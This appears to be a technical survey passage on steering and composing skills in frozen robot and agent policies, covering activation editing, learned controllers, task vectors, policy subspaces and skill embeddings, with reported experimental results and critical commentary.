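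The argument holds exactly for this policy, but it doesn't rule out every contrast vector. The activations can differ if the agent's situation already differs before it acts, as when a driving policy encounters another car in one case and a clear road in the other.

Memory can also help a network represent an agent's current target. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that were heading for coloured squares. The networks received the history of each episode but no label for the agent's current target. A linear classifier could identify the target about 50% of the time from activations in the middle of the network, compared with about 30% in the early layers. Its predictions improved as the agent took more steps towards the target. The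 activations could therefore differ for two agents on the same square that were heading for different colours.

But memory helps only if the episodes differed before the fork. If two episodes are identical up to that point and the policy then picks a route at random, its activations just before the choice must be the same in both, whether or not it has memory. Poupart and colleagues put the fork at the very start, so a memory of earlier observations would not have changed their result.

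The argument does not apply to many robot policies, because they start from random numbers, so the same camera image can produce different activations before the robot moves. Some of those activations may already make success more likely, which could help explain why COAST worked better on robots than in the gridworld.

Another way to get a non-zero contrast is to edit the observation, as Mini and colleagues did when they removed the cheese. In the gridworld, one could try blocking the lower route with a wall, if the policy could see walls and had learned to go round them. Poupart and colleagues tested only contrasts between episodes sorted by the route taken, so the failure of those contrasts is little evidence about whether editing the observation would work.

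PGS only works if the wanted behaviour appears in the data at least occasionally, either by chance or because someone supplies demonstrations. If every recorded episode follows the lower route, every episode has the same return. Subtracting the average return then leaves zero for each episode, so v is zero.

### Adjusting the push while a robot moves

A constant push often works poorly for a task with several stages. A robot may have to lift a mug high on the way to a microwave and then lower it to put it inside. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a constant push made the arm hit the top of the microwave.

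The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion weights, on each LIBERO suite and then froze it. They used Häon and colleagues' method to select ten units related to words such as "up", "left" and "forward", and compared two ways of varying the units' values during an episode.

One is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the gap e between a target and the current measurement. At each step, it sets all ten units to

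4.0e_t + 0.5(e₀ + … + e_t) + 1.0(e_t − e_{t−1}),

limited to the range from 0 to 20. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. If the arm stays half a metre below its target height, the first term contributes 2.0, the last contributes nothing, and the middle term grows by 0.25 per step. The researchers choose the three constants, so the PID controller needs no training.

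The other controller is a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the activations of the ten units, their latest changes, its own previous output and the time elapsed, and sets a separate value for each unit. Its reward combines height or speed with success at the task. The researchers trained a new controller for every task and started it from the PID controller's behaviour. Without this starting point, success fell from 75% to 65%.

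Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the unsteered robot succeeded 71.4% of the time. A constant value of 20 cut this to 27.4% when steering height and to under 2% when steering speed. With the learned controllers, the robot succeeded 73.9% and 76.1% of the time, but they hardly changed the arm's average height or its average speed, which was about 14.2 cm/s both with and without the speed controller.

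Another set of pick-and-place tasks, from BridgeData V2, gives better evidence of steering. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A constant value of 20 made the arm faster still, at 25.2 cm/s, but success dropped to 14.9%, so the controller achieved a useful compromise between speed and success.

The researchers also steered a second VLA, X-VLA, on one LIBERO suite. A measure of how high and how long the arm stayed above a threshold rose from 162 to 400 with no loss of success, but the arm's average height fell slightly. The measure adds up over the episode and can rise just because the robot takes longer, so the increase is weak evidence that the controller made the arm reach higher.

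### Controlling a group of drones

Das, Chiu and colleagues used a controller with more freedom in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026). Their frozen policy flies eight simulated quadrotor drones to separate goals in a room with pillars. Each drone runs its own copy of the policy, which observes the drone's state, its two nearest neighbours and nearby obstacles. The policy combines these inputs into an activation with 30 entries, which the researchers edit.

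They trained a sparse autoencoder on this activation and then froze the autoencoder as well. For each task, they selected the features that correlated most consistently with a relevant measurement, such as velocity or the shape of the formation. A new steering policy learned by reinforcement learning to change each selected feature ℓ to

ℓ′ = mℓ + c,

choosing a new gain m and offset c at every time step. The offset moves the activation along a fixed direction, as ordinary steering does, while the gain strengthens or weakens whatever signal is already there. The frozen later layers turn the edited activation into rotor commands.

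In one task, each drone had to follow a prescribed velocity. In another, two groups of four had to fly in squares with half-metre sides. The table shows averages over 1,000 room layouts. "Safe arrivals" is the share of drones that reach their goals without a collision, and formation error is the average relative deviation from the distances in a perfect square.

| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Safe arrivals | Formation error | Safe arrivals |
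|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.322 | 89% | 0.280 | 99.7% |
| Constant push along one feature | 0.305 | 88% | 0.466 | 0% |
| Learned correction to rotor commands | 0.269 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 94% |
| Learned gains only | 0.318 | 86% | 0.276 | 99% |
| Learned offsets only | 0.129 | 86% | 0.096 | 81% |
| Learned gains and offsets | 0.085 | 90% | 0.086 | 99% |

The offsets did most of the steering, but on their own they caused many more collisions. Adding the gains, which contributed little by themselves, kept the drones safe. The correction to the rotor commands had the same information, reward and amount of training as the activation edit, so these alone can't explain why the edit worked better.

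Choosing a small set of features also helped. When the steering policy could edit all 30 activation entries directly, the formation error rose to 0.797 and only 13% of drones arrived safely. Passing the activation through the autoencoder without editing any features made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning the original policy for formation flying reduced the error only to 0.199, with 89% safe arrivals. This comparison is harder to interpret. The steering policy's inputs include all three teammates and the desired side length, while the original policy's inputs include only its two nearest neighbours. If the fine-tuned policy kept those inputs, it had less information than the steering policy.

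The researchers also ran the formation controller on four real drones, with all computation on board. They show example flights in which the drones stayed close together, but report no success rates.

### Choosing a subgoal and keeping to it

A controller that makes a new choice at every time step can be hard to train if the reward comes only at the end of a long task. Kobayashi and colleagues address this with controllers that choose a subgoal, such as "go to blue", and hold it until the agent arrives.

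Their agents must visit coloured squares in a fixed order and receive a reward only after completing the whole sequence. One environment is a 7×7 grid. In the other, the model controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The researchers first trained a sequence model to predict the actions of experts doing shorter tasks, without giving it the experts' goals, and then froze its weights.

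They intervene in the model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. If e is this list at one layer, the intervention changes it to

e + Ue,

where U is a matrix. Like the effect of a change to the weights, the size of this edit depends on the current activations.

To check that such changes could control the model, the researchers used labelled data to train one matrix for each subgoal. Turning the matrices on in sequence led the model through longer tasks with a high success rate, even when the subgoals came in an order it had not seen. Control worked best near the middle of the network, although a classifier could still identify the subgoal from later layers. So the layer where information is easiest to read isn't always the best place to steer the model.

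The researchers then removed the labels. They trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the matrices itself from a skill code z with eight entries. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ and mixes it with the previous one:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t)z_{t−1}.

The switch β lies between 0 and 1, where values near 0 keep the old code and values near 1 replace it. The metacontroller is trained to help the frozen model predict the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information the code carries. During training, the metacontroller also receives the later part of each episode, because an expert's first few steps may not reveal which colour it is heading for.

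After training, β was close to 1 when the experts changed subgoals and close to 0 the rest of the time, even though nobody had labelled the changes.

In the final stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, they replaced the part that needs future information with a new policy. This policy chooses z using only the activations so far, and each choice lasts until the switch changes it. Reinforcement learning trains only this policy.

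The grid test required visiting 12 coloured squares in order, twice as many as in the earlier tasks. With reinforcement learning on its ordinary actions, the model initially had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence, and it failed to learn within a million episodes. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments.

The difference in the number of choices helps explain this. The 12 squares form six subgoals, and each subgoal is one of four familiar pairs of colours. If every code led reliably to one pair, random choices would complete the task once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Real codes are less reliable. In the ant environment, forcing a "go to blue" code partway through an episode raised the rate of reaching the target from 23% to 36%. When the ant had to move between two colours in an order it had never followed during training, forcing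 the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random sampling before the final stage of training, so they may not be the best available.

Holding a code for several steps also mattered. A version that chose a new code at every step succeeded more often than ordinary reinforcement learning at the start of training, but it didn't improve.

### Revealing a skill or adding one

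Even when a policy is frozen, a new behaviour may not come from it. A controller that could set every activation in the last hidden layer could produce almost any action, and the frozen policy would then contribute little more than the final conversion of activations into motor commands.

PGS is far from that extreme. Its vector stays the same throughout the episode, so every response to a new observation still comes from the frozen policy. In the gridworld, the policy could already complete both routes, and the vector changed how often it chose each one. PGS therefore arguably revealed, or at least drew out, an existing ability of the policy.

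In a third drone task, by contrast, the steering policy added a new skill. Das and colleagues placed three surveillance cameras in the room and rewarded the drones for staying out of view. The frozen policy had never encountered a camera and had no input that could detect one, so only the steering policy received information about them. It cut camera sightings of drones from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, while safe arrivals fell only from 92% to 91%. The ability to avoid the cameras must have come from the steering policy, although the ability to fly and avoid pillars came largely from the frozen policy.

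The learned VLA controller receives no images, but it could still learn when a task usually needs a push, because it receives the elapsed time and the researchers trained it separately for each task. On LIBERO, success rose without a matching rise in height or speed, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

There is stronger evidence that the metacontroller uses subgoals already present in the sequence model. The classifier could detect these subgoals before any controller existed, and the labelled controllers generally worked better on models that had trained for longer. If the controllers had supplied the skills on their own, the quality of the frozen model should have mattered less. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually fired only once, at the beginning, and the reinforcement learning that followed almost never succeeded.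 The ability to reach a colour therefore seems to come mostly from the frozen model, while the new policy learns the order to visit the colours in.

A controller starts adding a skill when the behaviour depends on information or decisions that the frozen policy does not supply. One test would be to train the same controller on a weaker version of the policy, or on randomly chosen features. If it learned the behaviour just as well, the original policy could not have contributed much. The failed correction to the drones' rotor commands suggests that the frozen layers contributed something, but it doesn't show whether they supplied a skill for flying in formation or just made the drones easier to control.

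## The view that skills are best combined as changes to the weights

Steering a frozen policy works best when the policy can already perform the behaviour, but fine-tuning can teach it something new. Advocates of this view treat the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, as the skill. They can store it, scale it, add it to other task vectors, or subtract it to recover the original policy exactly.

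A policy with several such changes added to its weights is still one network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. It may also behave better than several policies whose actions are averaged. If one policy steers left around a tree and another steers right, averaging their actions steers straight into the tree. A network with both changes in its weights computes a single action, which could be to steer left or right.

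The approach also has drawbacks. Each skill needs its own demonstrations or reward and its own round of training, and a full task vector has as many entries as the network has weights. Two weight changes that each work alone may fail when combined.

### Task arithmetic

*Editing models with task arithmetic* showed in 2023 that adding or subtracting task vectors can change a pretrained model in predictable ways. Adding the vectors for two tasks can improve the model at both. Subtracting a task's vector steers the model away from what it would learn from fine-tuning on that task.

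Task vectors can also complete analogies. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A),

and the sum on the right can improve the model at D without any data from D. For a walking robot, A and B might be walking and running on carpet, and C and D walking and running on ice. The formula assumes that learning to run changes the weights in the same way on both surfaces.

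The 2023 work dealt with pretrained models in general, but policies are harder to merge because their mistakes accumulate. An image classifier that is wrong 1% more often after merging is 1% worse, while a merged policy that chooses a wrong action 1% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake. Any mistake could leave the agent in a situation that neither skill's training covered.

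### A library of low-rank skills

In *Skill Expansion and Composition in Parameter Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced the storage each skill needs and let the mixture of skills change from moment to moment. Their method, PSEC, keeps a pretrained policy's weights W₀ fixed and represents each new skill as a low-rank update, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a full update has 65,536 entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 4,096 together.

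A layer that uses k skills has the weights

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … + α_kB_kA_k.

A small extra network computes the coefficients α₁, …, α_k from the agent's current state. The researchers train this network on a few demonstrations of the combined task, holding W₀ and all the skills fixed. PSEC therefore resembles the learned controllers of the previous section, but its coefficients scale changes to the weights instead of changes to the activations.

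In the first test, the policy had to earn reward while staying safe, and it was trained only on recorded data. The researchers trained W₀ to imitate all the recordings. They trained one update on the same recordings with more emphasis on actions that led to high reward, and another with more emphasis on safe actions. They then trained the mixing network on a small set of demonstrations that were both safe and successful.

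To test whether it matters where the skills are combined, the researchers built two other versions, one that averages the actions of separate policies and one that mixes the policies' outputs slightly earlier, while each is still refining random numbers into an action. The table gives averages over nine driving tasks and over eight tasks in which simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle. A cost below 1 counts as safe. FISOR is an earlier method for learning safe policies from recordings.

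| Method | Reward, driving | Cost, driving | Reward, other tasks | Cost, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0.72 | 10.58 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Skills mixed as actions | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.58 | 3.20 |
| Skills mixed during refinement | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| Skills mixed as weights (PSEC) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

PSEC was the only one of the three mixing methods that was safe on all 17 tasks. The other two earned more reward, so PSEC balanced safety and reward better but was not better in every respect. FISOR was also safe on all 17 tasks. PSEC earned clearly more reward than FISOR on the driving tasks, but hardly more on the others.

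In one driving task, the mixing network gave more weight to the safety skill near obstacles and on bends, and more to the reward skill on clear, straight roads. On a different set of tasks, changing coefficients did better than fixed ones that the researchers had tuned by hand. Part of PSEC's success therefore comes from choosing a good mixture at each moment, which a fixed sum of task vectors cannot do.

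Those other tasks required a simulated robot to stand, then walk, then run, with only ten demonstrations each of walking and running. Starting from a policy that could stand, PSEC scored 688 out of 1,000 at walking. Mixing during refinement scored 321, mixing actions scored 66, and training a new network from scratch scored 59. At running, training from scratch scored 25.5, while PSEC scored 221 when its library held only standing and 247 when it also held walking. Most of the improvement therefore came from starting with a pretrained policy, not from adding the second skill.

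The low rank may have helped because ten demonstrations are easy to overfit. Liu and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 64 and got the best walking score with 8. Every rank scored higher than the 424 they got by storing the skill in small additional networks.

### Why averaging separate networks usually fails

All of PSEC's skills are changes to the same W₀. Two networks trained from different random starting points have no shared base, and averaging their weights usually gives a network that performs neither task.

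One reason is that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) returns x for any positive x when w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25, and also when w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 4. Averaging these two sets of weights gives w₁ = w₂ = 2.125, and the resulting network returns about 4.5x instead of x.

Larger networks have many more such alternatives, including the same hidden units in a different order. Two policies may also solve a task with different strategies, and their average would then be hard to interpret even if the units matched.

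These problems don't arise if training keeps the networks compatible. One way is to train the mixtures themselves. Another is to penalise each new network for moving away from an earlier one.

### Training a whole line of policies

Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mixtures. Their simplest version has two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, called anchors. Every number z between 0 and 1 gives a policy with the weights

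θ = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂.

During training, the method draws many random values of z, builds the policy for each and runs an episode with it. It then adjusts both anchors to raise the average return. An episode with z = 0.8 affects θ₁ four times as strongly as θ₂, because the policy's weights are 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂.

The easiest solution would be to make the anchors identical, since every mixture would then be the same good policy. To prevent this, the training objective subtracts a penalty:

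average return − β cos²(θ₁, θ₂).

The squared cosine is 1 when the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. β sets the strength of the penalty. With more than two anchors, the method sums the penalties over all pairs, and the policies fill a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape instead of a line.

Training on random mixtures makes most of the line usable, but a few mixtures can still perform badly even when the average return is high.

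Gaya and colleagues wanted the line to help an agent adapt to changed conditions. An environment often contains redundant information, so different policies may rely on different sensors. If a sensor fails, some policy on the line may still work. The agent tries several values of z for about an episode each and keeps the best. In one example, they hid 20% of a simulated four-legged robot's observations and tried five values, and the policy at z = 0 could still walk.

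The difference θ₁ − θ₂ is a direction in weight space, and z controls how far the policy moves along it. Nobody chooses in advance what this direction does, unlike a task vector for running, which comes from training on running. The policies on the line all learn the same task, and only testing them shows how they differ.

A follow-up from 2022, *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning*, extends the method to a sequence of tasks. Each new task adds an anchor, but the method keeps it only if it allows a clearly better policy than mixing the old anchors does. The number of stored networks can therefore grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

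### Keeping humanoid controllers close together

*Policy-space Interpolation for Physics-based Characters* (Rocca, Andrews and Erleben, 2025) uses a penalty to make separately trained skills compatible. Each policy makes a simulated human figure move in one style, such as jogging or crouching. The networks are small, with about 34,000 weights.

They trained a walking policy first, without any constraint. Each later policy had the usual objectives of resembling a motion clip and reaching a target, plus a penalty

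γ‖θ − θ_ref‖²,

where θ_ref is the weights of an existing policy for a similar motion and γ is between 0.02 and 0.05. The policies form a branching chain. Jogging stays close to walking, and running stays close to jogging. On another branch, sneaking stays close to walking, crouching to sneaking, moving on all fours to crouching, and crawling to moving on all fours.

All 100 random mixtures of walking, crouching and running produced stable, recognisable variations. When the researchers added crawling and standing idle, 74.6% of 355 mixtures worked. Crawling caused most of the failures, although it still worked with small additions of the other skills. With seven dances, 65% of 150 mixtures worked, but about half of those that combined substantial amounts of two dances failed.

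For upright motions, "worked" means only that the figure didn't fall over, so the percentages don't measure whether a mixture of two dances looks like either of them.

Rocca and colleagues attribute the pattern to the body positions each policy encounters. Walking and running pass through similar positions, so each policy gives sensible actions in states typical of the other. Crawling doesn't overlap with running in this way. The dances had less in common with each other than the walking styles did, and the researchers had not given the dances a common target to reach.

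The mixed policies moved almost exactly as the figure did when the researchers ran two policies and averaged their actions. On a measure of the distance between motions, the two versions of a half-walk, half-jog differed by only 0.006, while the same half-jog differed by 0.13 from an averaged walk and sneak. This is what one would expect of networks with similar weights. If f(θ) is the output and δ is a small change to the weights, then

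f(θ + ½δ) ≈ ½f(θ) + ½f(θ + δ),

so averaging the weights gives about the same result as averaging the outputs.

Here, the advantage of mixing weights was mostly computational, since only one network has to run instead of several. Mixing the weights of two policies instead of running both saved only about 6% of the time, because other parts of the simulation took over 90% of it. Mixing only one layer of the humanoid networks did, however, produce movements that would be hard to get by averaging actions. PSEC's results, by contrast, show large differences between mixing weights and mixing actions, but its skills and mixing networks differ too much from the ones here for a direct comparison.

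Extrapolating beyond the trained policies worked badly. When one skill had a coefficient of −0.02, the mixture still looked like the dominant skill and showed no sign of the opposite of the other skill. When the researchers started from walking and gave crouching or running a coefficient of −0.1, the agent fell. A direction between two working policies can therefore be unsafe to follow past either of them.

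The penalty also made some skills harder to learn. Rolling on the floor required weights too far from those for walking, so the researchers trained that policy without the penalty and switched to it when needed. They couldn't train a jump. They didn't test mixtures of policies trained without the penalty, so the evidence that the penalty made mixing possible is indirect. The main evidence is that the policies that mixed well had similar weights.

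### Searching a small space of complete policies

Another approach is to describe the entire policy with a few numbers instead of adding changes to it. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) compress networks with about a thousand weights into a latent space with very few dimensions, sometimes only two. Each point in this third kind of latent space stands for a complete set of weights, not for an activation or an extra input to the policy.

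They begin by giving 50,000 networks random weights and recording what each one does. They then keep the 5% with the most unusual behaviour. If d is the distribution of states that a policy visits and d_all is the average distribution over all the policies, its score is

H(d) + KL(d ‖ d_all).

The entropy H(d) is high when the policy visits many states. The second term is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence used for action KL, applied to states. It is high when the policy visits states that the others rarely visit.

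Next, an autoencoder learns to turn each set of weights into a short code and back. The rebuilt policies as a group should visit the same states as the original group, but their weights don't have to match the originals. This avoids the problem of the two networks with w₁ and w₂ swapped, because the method compares what policies do and can treat different weights with the same behaviour as equivalent.

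An earlier version of the method compared the policies' immediate actions. Immediate actions are a poor guide to long-term behaviour, because small differences can add up until two policies reach very different states.

Comparing visited states would normally require running every rebuilt policy after each training step. The researchers avoid this by reweighting episodes that they have already recorded. The weight of an episode is its probability under the rebuilt policies divided by its probability under the originals. Both probabilities contain the same factors for how the environment responds, so these cancel and leave

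Σ ∏ₜ π̂(a_t | s_t) / Σ ∏ₜ π(a_t | s_t),

where the upper sum runs over the rebuilt policies π̂ and the lower one over the originals π. The result can be differentiated with respect to the autoencoder's weights without a model of the environment.

Once the space exists, the experimenter can search it for a policy that earns any reward measurable in that environment. The search draws codes from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the corresponding policies, and shifts the distribution towards the codes whose policies earned more reward. The researchers used this search to make a robot arm spin clockwise or move fast, and a one-legged robot hop forwards, hop backwards or stand still.

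On a simple car task and on the arm, the method did about as well as standard reinforcement learning. Comparing visited states helped with the hopping robot, for which the earlier, action-based method had failed to produce a useful space. The new method was competitive with standard methods there, and in backward hopping, the best policy found by the search earned more reward than any of the policies used to build the space.

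The method can't produce behaviours much beyond those of random networks, though. If none of the 50,000 random networks comes close to a behaviour, the space is unlikely to contain it, and Fraschini and colleagues name this as the main limit on performance. The network that turns codes into weights is also non-linear, so a step in this space, unlike a task vector, can change the weights differently from different starting points.

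In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) also search a space of policies, but they represent each policy by a code instead of its weights. An encoder produces the code from a sample of the policy's states and actions. A single network takes the code as input, so its behaviour is changed by adjusting the code and not the weights. Training places policies with similar returns close together, and the search can follow a gradient towards a policy that meets several conditions, such as minimum returns on two rewards.

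### What reinforcement learning changes in a robot policy

The clearest link between weight changes and activation steering comes from a September 2026 study of vision-language-action models (VLAs). Oh and colleagues compared the weights of robot policies before and after reinforcement learning and found that much of the improvement came from a part of the network that does not depend on the camera input or the instruction.

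The policies were mainly π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, which refine random numbers into a movement over a fixed number of steps. Part of the action expert receives only the number of the current refinement step. The researchers call this part the Timestep Modules. In π0.5, it produces three vectors for each half-layer, a scale s, a shift b and a gate g, which enter the computation as follows:

u = (1 + s) × h̄ + b, h′ = h + g × F(u).

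Here h is the activation, h̄ is h adjusted to a standard size, F is the half-layer's main computation, and × multiplies entry by entry. With five refinement steps, s, b and g each take only five values, whatever the robot sees. So a change to the weights that produce b has the same effect as adding one of five fixed vectors to the activations.

To test how much these modules matter, the researchers took policies trained with reinforcement learning and restored the old weights in one part or the other. The table gives success rates. ManiSkill and CALVIN are two more sets of simulated robot tasks.

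| Model and tasks | Before | After | Only Timestep Modules changed | Only the other layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

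In π0.5, the Timestep Modules contain 28% of the action expert's weights and account for nearly all of the gain. In GR00T N1.5, by contrast, the two parts produced gains of 6.9 and 3.5 percentage points separately but 35.9 together, so most of the improvement depended on both. In GR00T N1.6, either part alone was enough.

The changes to the Timestep Modules were also low-rank. In π0.5, 6 to 30 directions accounted for 95% of the squared size of a typical change, compared with 250 to 650 after training by imitation. Keeping only the four largest directions in each matrix preserved most of the gain, and the success rate on MetaWorld was 66.6%. Removing only those four gave a success rate of 22.6%, far below that of the original policy.

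Reinforcement learning trains these modules only at the few refinement steps that the robot uses, whereas imitation normally trains them at every point in between. When the researchers restricted imitation to the same few steps, its changes were low-rank too, so the low rank of the reinforcement-learning changes doesn't mean that learning from reward finds simpler skills than imitation does.

They then tried to obtain the gain by steering alone. They left the original π0.5 weights as they were and added

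α(b_after − b_before)

to the activations in every half-layer and at every refinement step. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the best of the four strengths recovered.

| Tasks | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | After reinforcement learning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 73.2% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
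| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% | 60.3% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 48.4% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 63.8% | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 57.2% | 69.2% | 62.9% |

A set of fixed vectors can therefore reproduce roughly half or more of what reinforcement learning achieved. But the best strength differed across the three LIBERO suites (0.5, 1 and 2), and at α = 2 steering made the robot worse on LIBERO-Goal than no steering. Reporting the best of four results also makes the method look better than it is. At α = 1, which is exactly the shift that training produced, steering recovered only about 15% of the gain on LIBERO-Goal and 28% on ManiSkill. The 89.5% on LIBERO-Object is less impressive because there were only 3.8 percentage points to recover.

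This test had no random-direction control, but a related one did. The researchers steered policies already trained with reinforcement learning, using the shift from a single half-layer and refinement step. They intervened only when the activation along that direction differed from its average in successful episodes. Success rose by 2 to 4 percentage points on all five sets of tasks, while random vectors of the same size never raised it by more than 0.5 points, so the direction mattered, at least for these small gains.

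Oh and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. When training on two tasks had shifted the weights in similar directions, the same policies tended to do well or badly on both. The correlation averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.79 across tasks, which suggests that related skills change the weights in related ways. The researchers didn't add the shifts for two tasks together, so it is unknown whether one robot could use both.

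## The view that adjustable skills should be built in during pretraining

Most of the directions described so far are applied to a policy that was not trained with them. Adding a vector to the policy's activations can give later layers inputs they have never received, and adding two task vectors to its weights produces a network that nobody has run before. The policy may still behave sensibly, but only testing can show whether it does.

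Advocates of built-in skills would give the policy a skill code z from the start of pretraining and reward it for behaving as the code specifies. By the end of pretraining, the policy has acted under many codes, so a new code is not an unusual input. Gaya and colleagues applied the same principle to weights when they trained their line of policies.

An extra input gives control only if training makes the policy depend on it. Fei and colleagues, for example, found VLAs that ignored their written instructions, which are also inputs meant for control. A method for learning skill codes therefore has to penalize the policy for ignoring the code z.

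### Rewarding distinguishable behaviour

In adversarial skill embeddings (ASE), the method of Peng and colleagues, the reward at each step has two parts:

r = −ln(1 − D(s, s′)) + β ln q(z | s, s′),

where s and s′ are successive states of a simulated human figure and β sets the balance between the parts.

D is a network trained to distinguish the policy's movements from recorded human ones. It outputs the estimated probability that a movement came from the recordings. If the policy raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the first part of the reward rises from 0.11 to 2.30.

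The encoder q is another network that predicts the code from the movement. If two codes produced the same movement, the encoder could not distinguish them, and the policy would receive less reward under both.

All codes have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The encoder's estimate μ is a point on the same sphere, and ln q equals κ(μ · z) plus a constant, where κ is a fixed scale. The product μ · z is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for an estimate at right angles to the code and −1 for the opposite point. Peng and colleagues chose a sphere because, if codes could have any length, a later controller could pick one far outside the range used in pretraining, which could produce unnatural movements. Because the length is fixed, steering can change a code's direction but has no strength setting.

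A policy trained with one code per episode may keep acting on the first code after the code changes. To prevent this, the researchers switched codes during episodes. They also added a penalty that pushes the KL divergence between the action probabilities under two codes to match the distance between the codes.

The recordings were 187 clips, about half an hour in total, of people walking, running and fighting with a sword and shield. Pretraining covered about ten years of simulated time and took ten days on a single graphics processor. One episode in ten started with the figure on the ground. The policy learned to get up even though none of the clips shows anyone doing so, which shows that the codes can produce movements that aren't in the clips.

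### Choosing codes for a task

For a new task, the high-level policy chooses a code z six times a second. The frozen policy acts thirty times a second, so each code lasts for five actions.

The high-level policy picks a code on the sphere by drawing a point from a bell-shaped distribution and rescaling it to length 1. At first the distribution is centred on the middle of the sphere, so every direction is equally likely. As training shifts the centre outwards, the codes concentrate around one direction, so the policy can move from trying everything to repeating what works. In two dimensions, with a spread of 0.1 and the centre at a distance of 1, most codes would lie within about 12 degrees of their average direction.

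The table compares this with training a separate policy from scratch for each task. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the results without the encoder's part of the reward.

| Task | Trained from scratch | ASE | ASE without the encoder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a target with the sword tip | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Move at a given speed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Walk one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
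| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Knock over an object | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Rewarding distinguishable behaviour clearly made the codes more useful. Leaving out the penalty on action probabilities changed the scores by no more than 0.03, so the penalty mattered much less for these tasks.

Training from scratch still scored higher on four of the five tasks. Peng and colleagues attribute this to unnatural movements, such as flinging the body towards the target, which the frozen policy hardly allows. That restriction is useful for animation but a disadvantage for someone who only wants the task done. The gap was large, at 0.22, on the task of going to a location.

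### When adding codes has a mathematical basis

ASE's reward doesn't imply that adding two codes should combine two behaviours. If the codes describe rewards instead, there is a theory that predicts the effect of adding them.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of two measurable features, r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. The return adds up rewards over time, so for any fixed policy the expected return is the same weighted sum of two totals:

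Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a).

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the policy's successor features, the expected discounted sums of φ₁ and φ₂ when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterward. Once we have learned them, we can compute the policy's value for any weights on φ₁ and φ₂ without running it again.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *The Option Keyboard*, combine this with a rule known as generalised policy improvement. For each possible action, the agent looks up the value under every policy it knows and keeps the highest. It then takes the action whose highest value is largest:

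action = argmax_a max_j Q_j(s, a),

where j runs over the known policies.

For example, a delivery robot stands at a junction with three corridors. It has one policy that collects letters and another that collects parcels. The second and third columns give each policy's successor features, and the last two give the best value for two choices of weights.

| First move | Letter policy: letters, parcels | Parcel policy: letters, parcels | Best value, weights (1, 1) | Best value, weights (1, −1) |
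|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, 0 | 6, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 7, 5 | 5, 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 6 | 0, 10 | 10 | −5 |

The letter policy alone sends the robot left, and the parcel policy alone sends it right. With equal weights, the robot takes the middle corridor. Mixing the two policies' action probabilities would instead send it left half the time and right the other half. With weights (1, −1), the robot collects letters and avoids parcels, so a negative coefficient has a predictable effect here.

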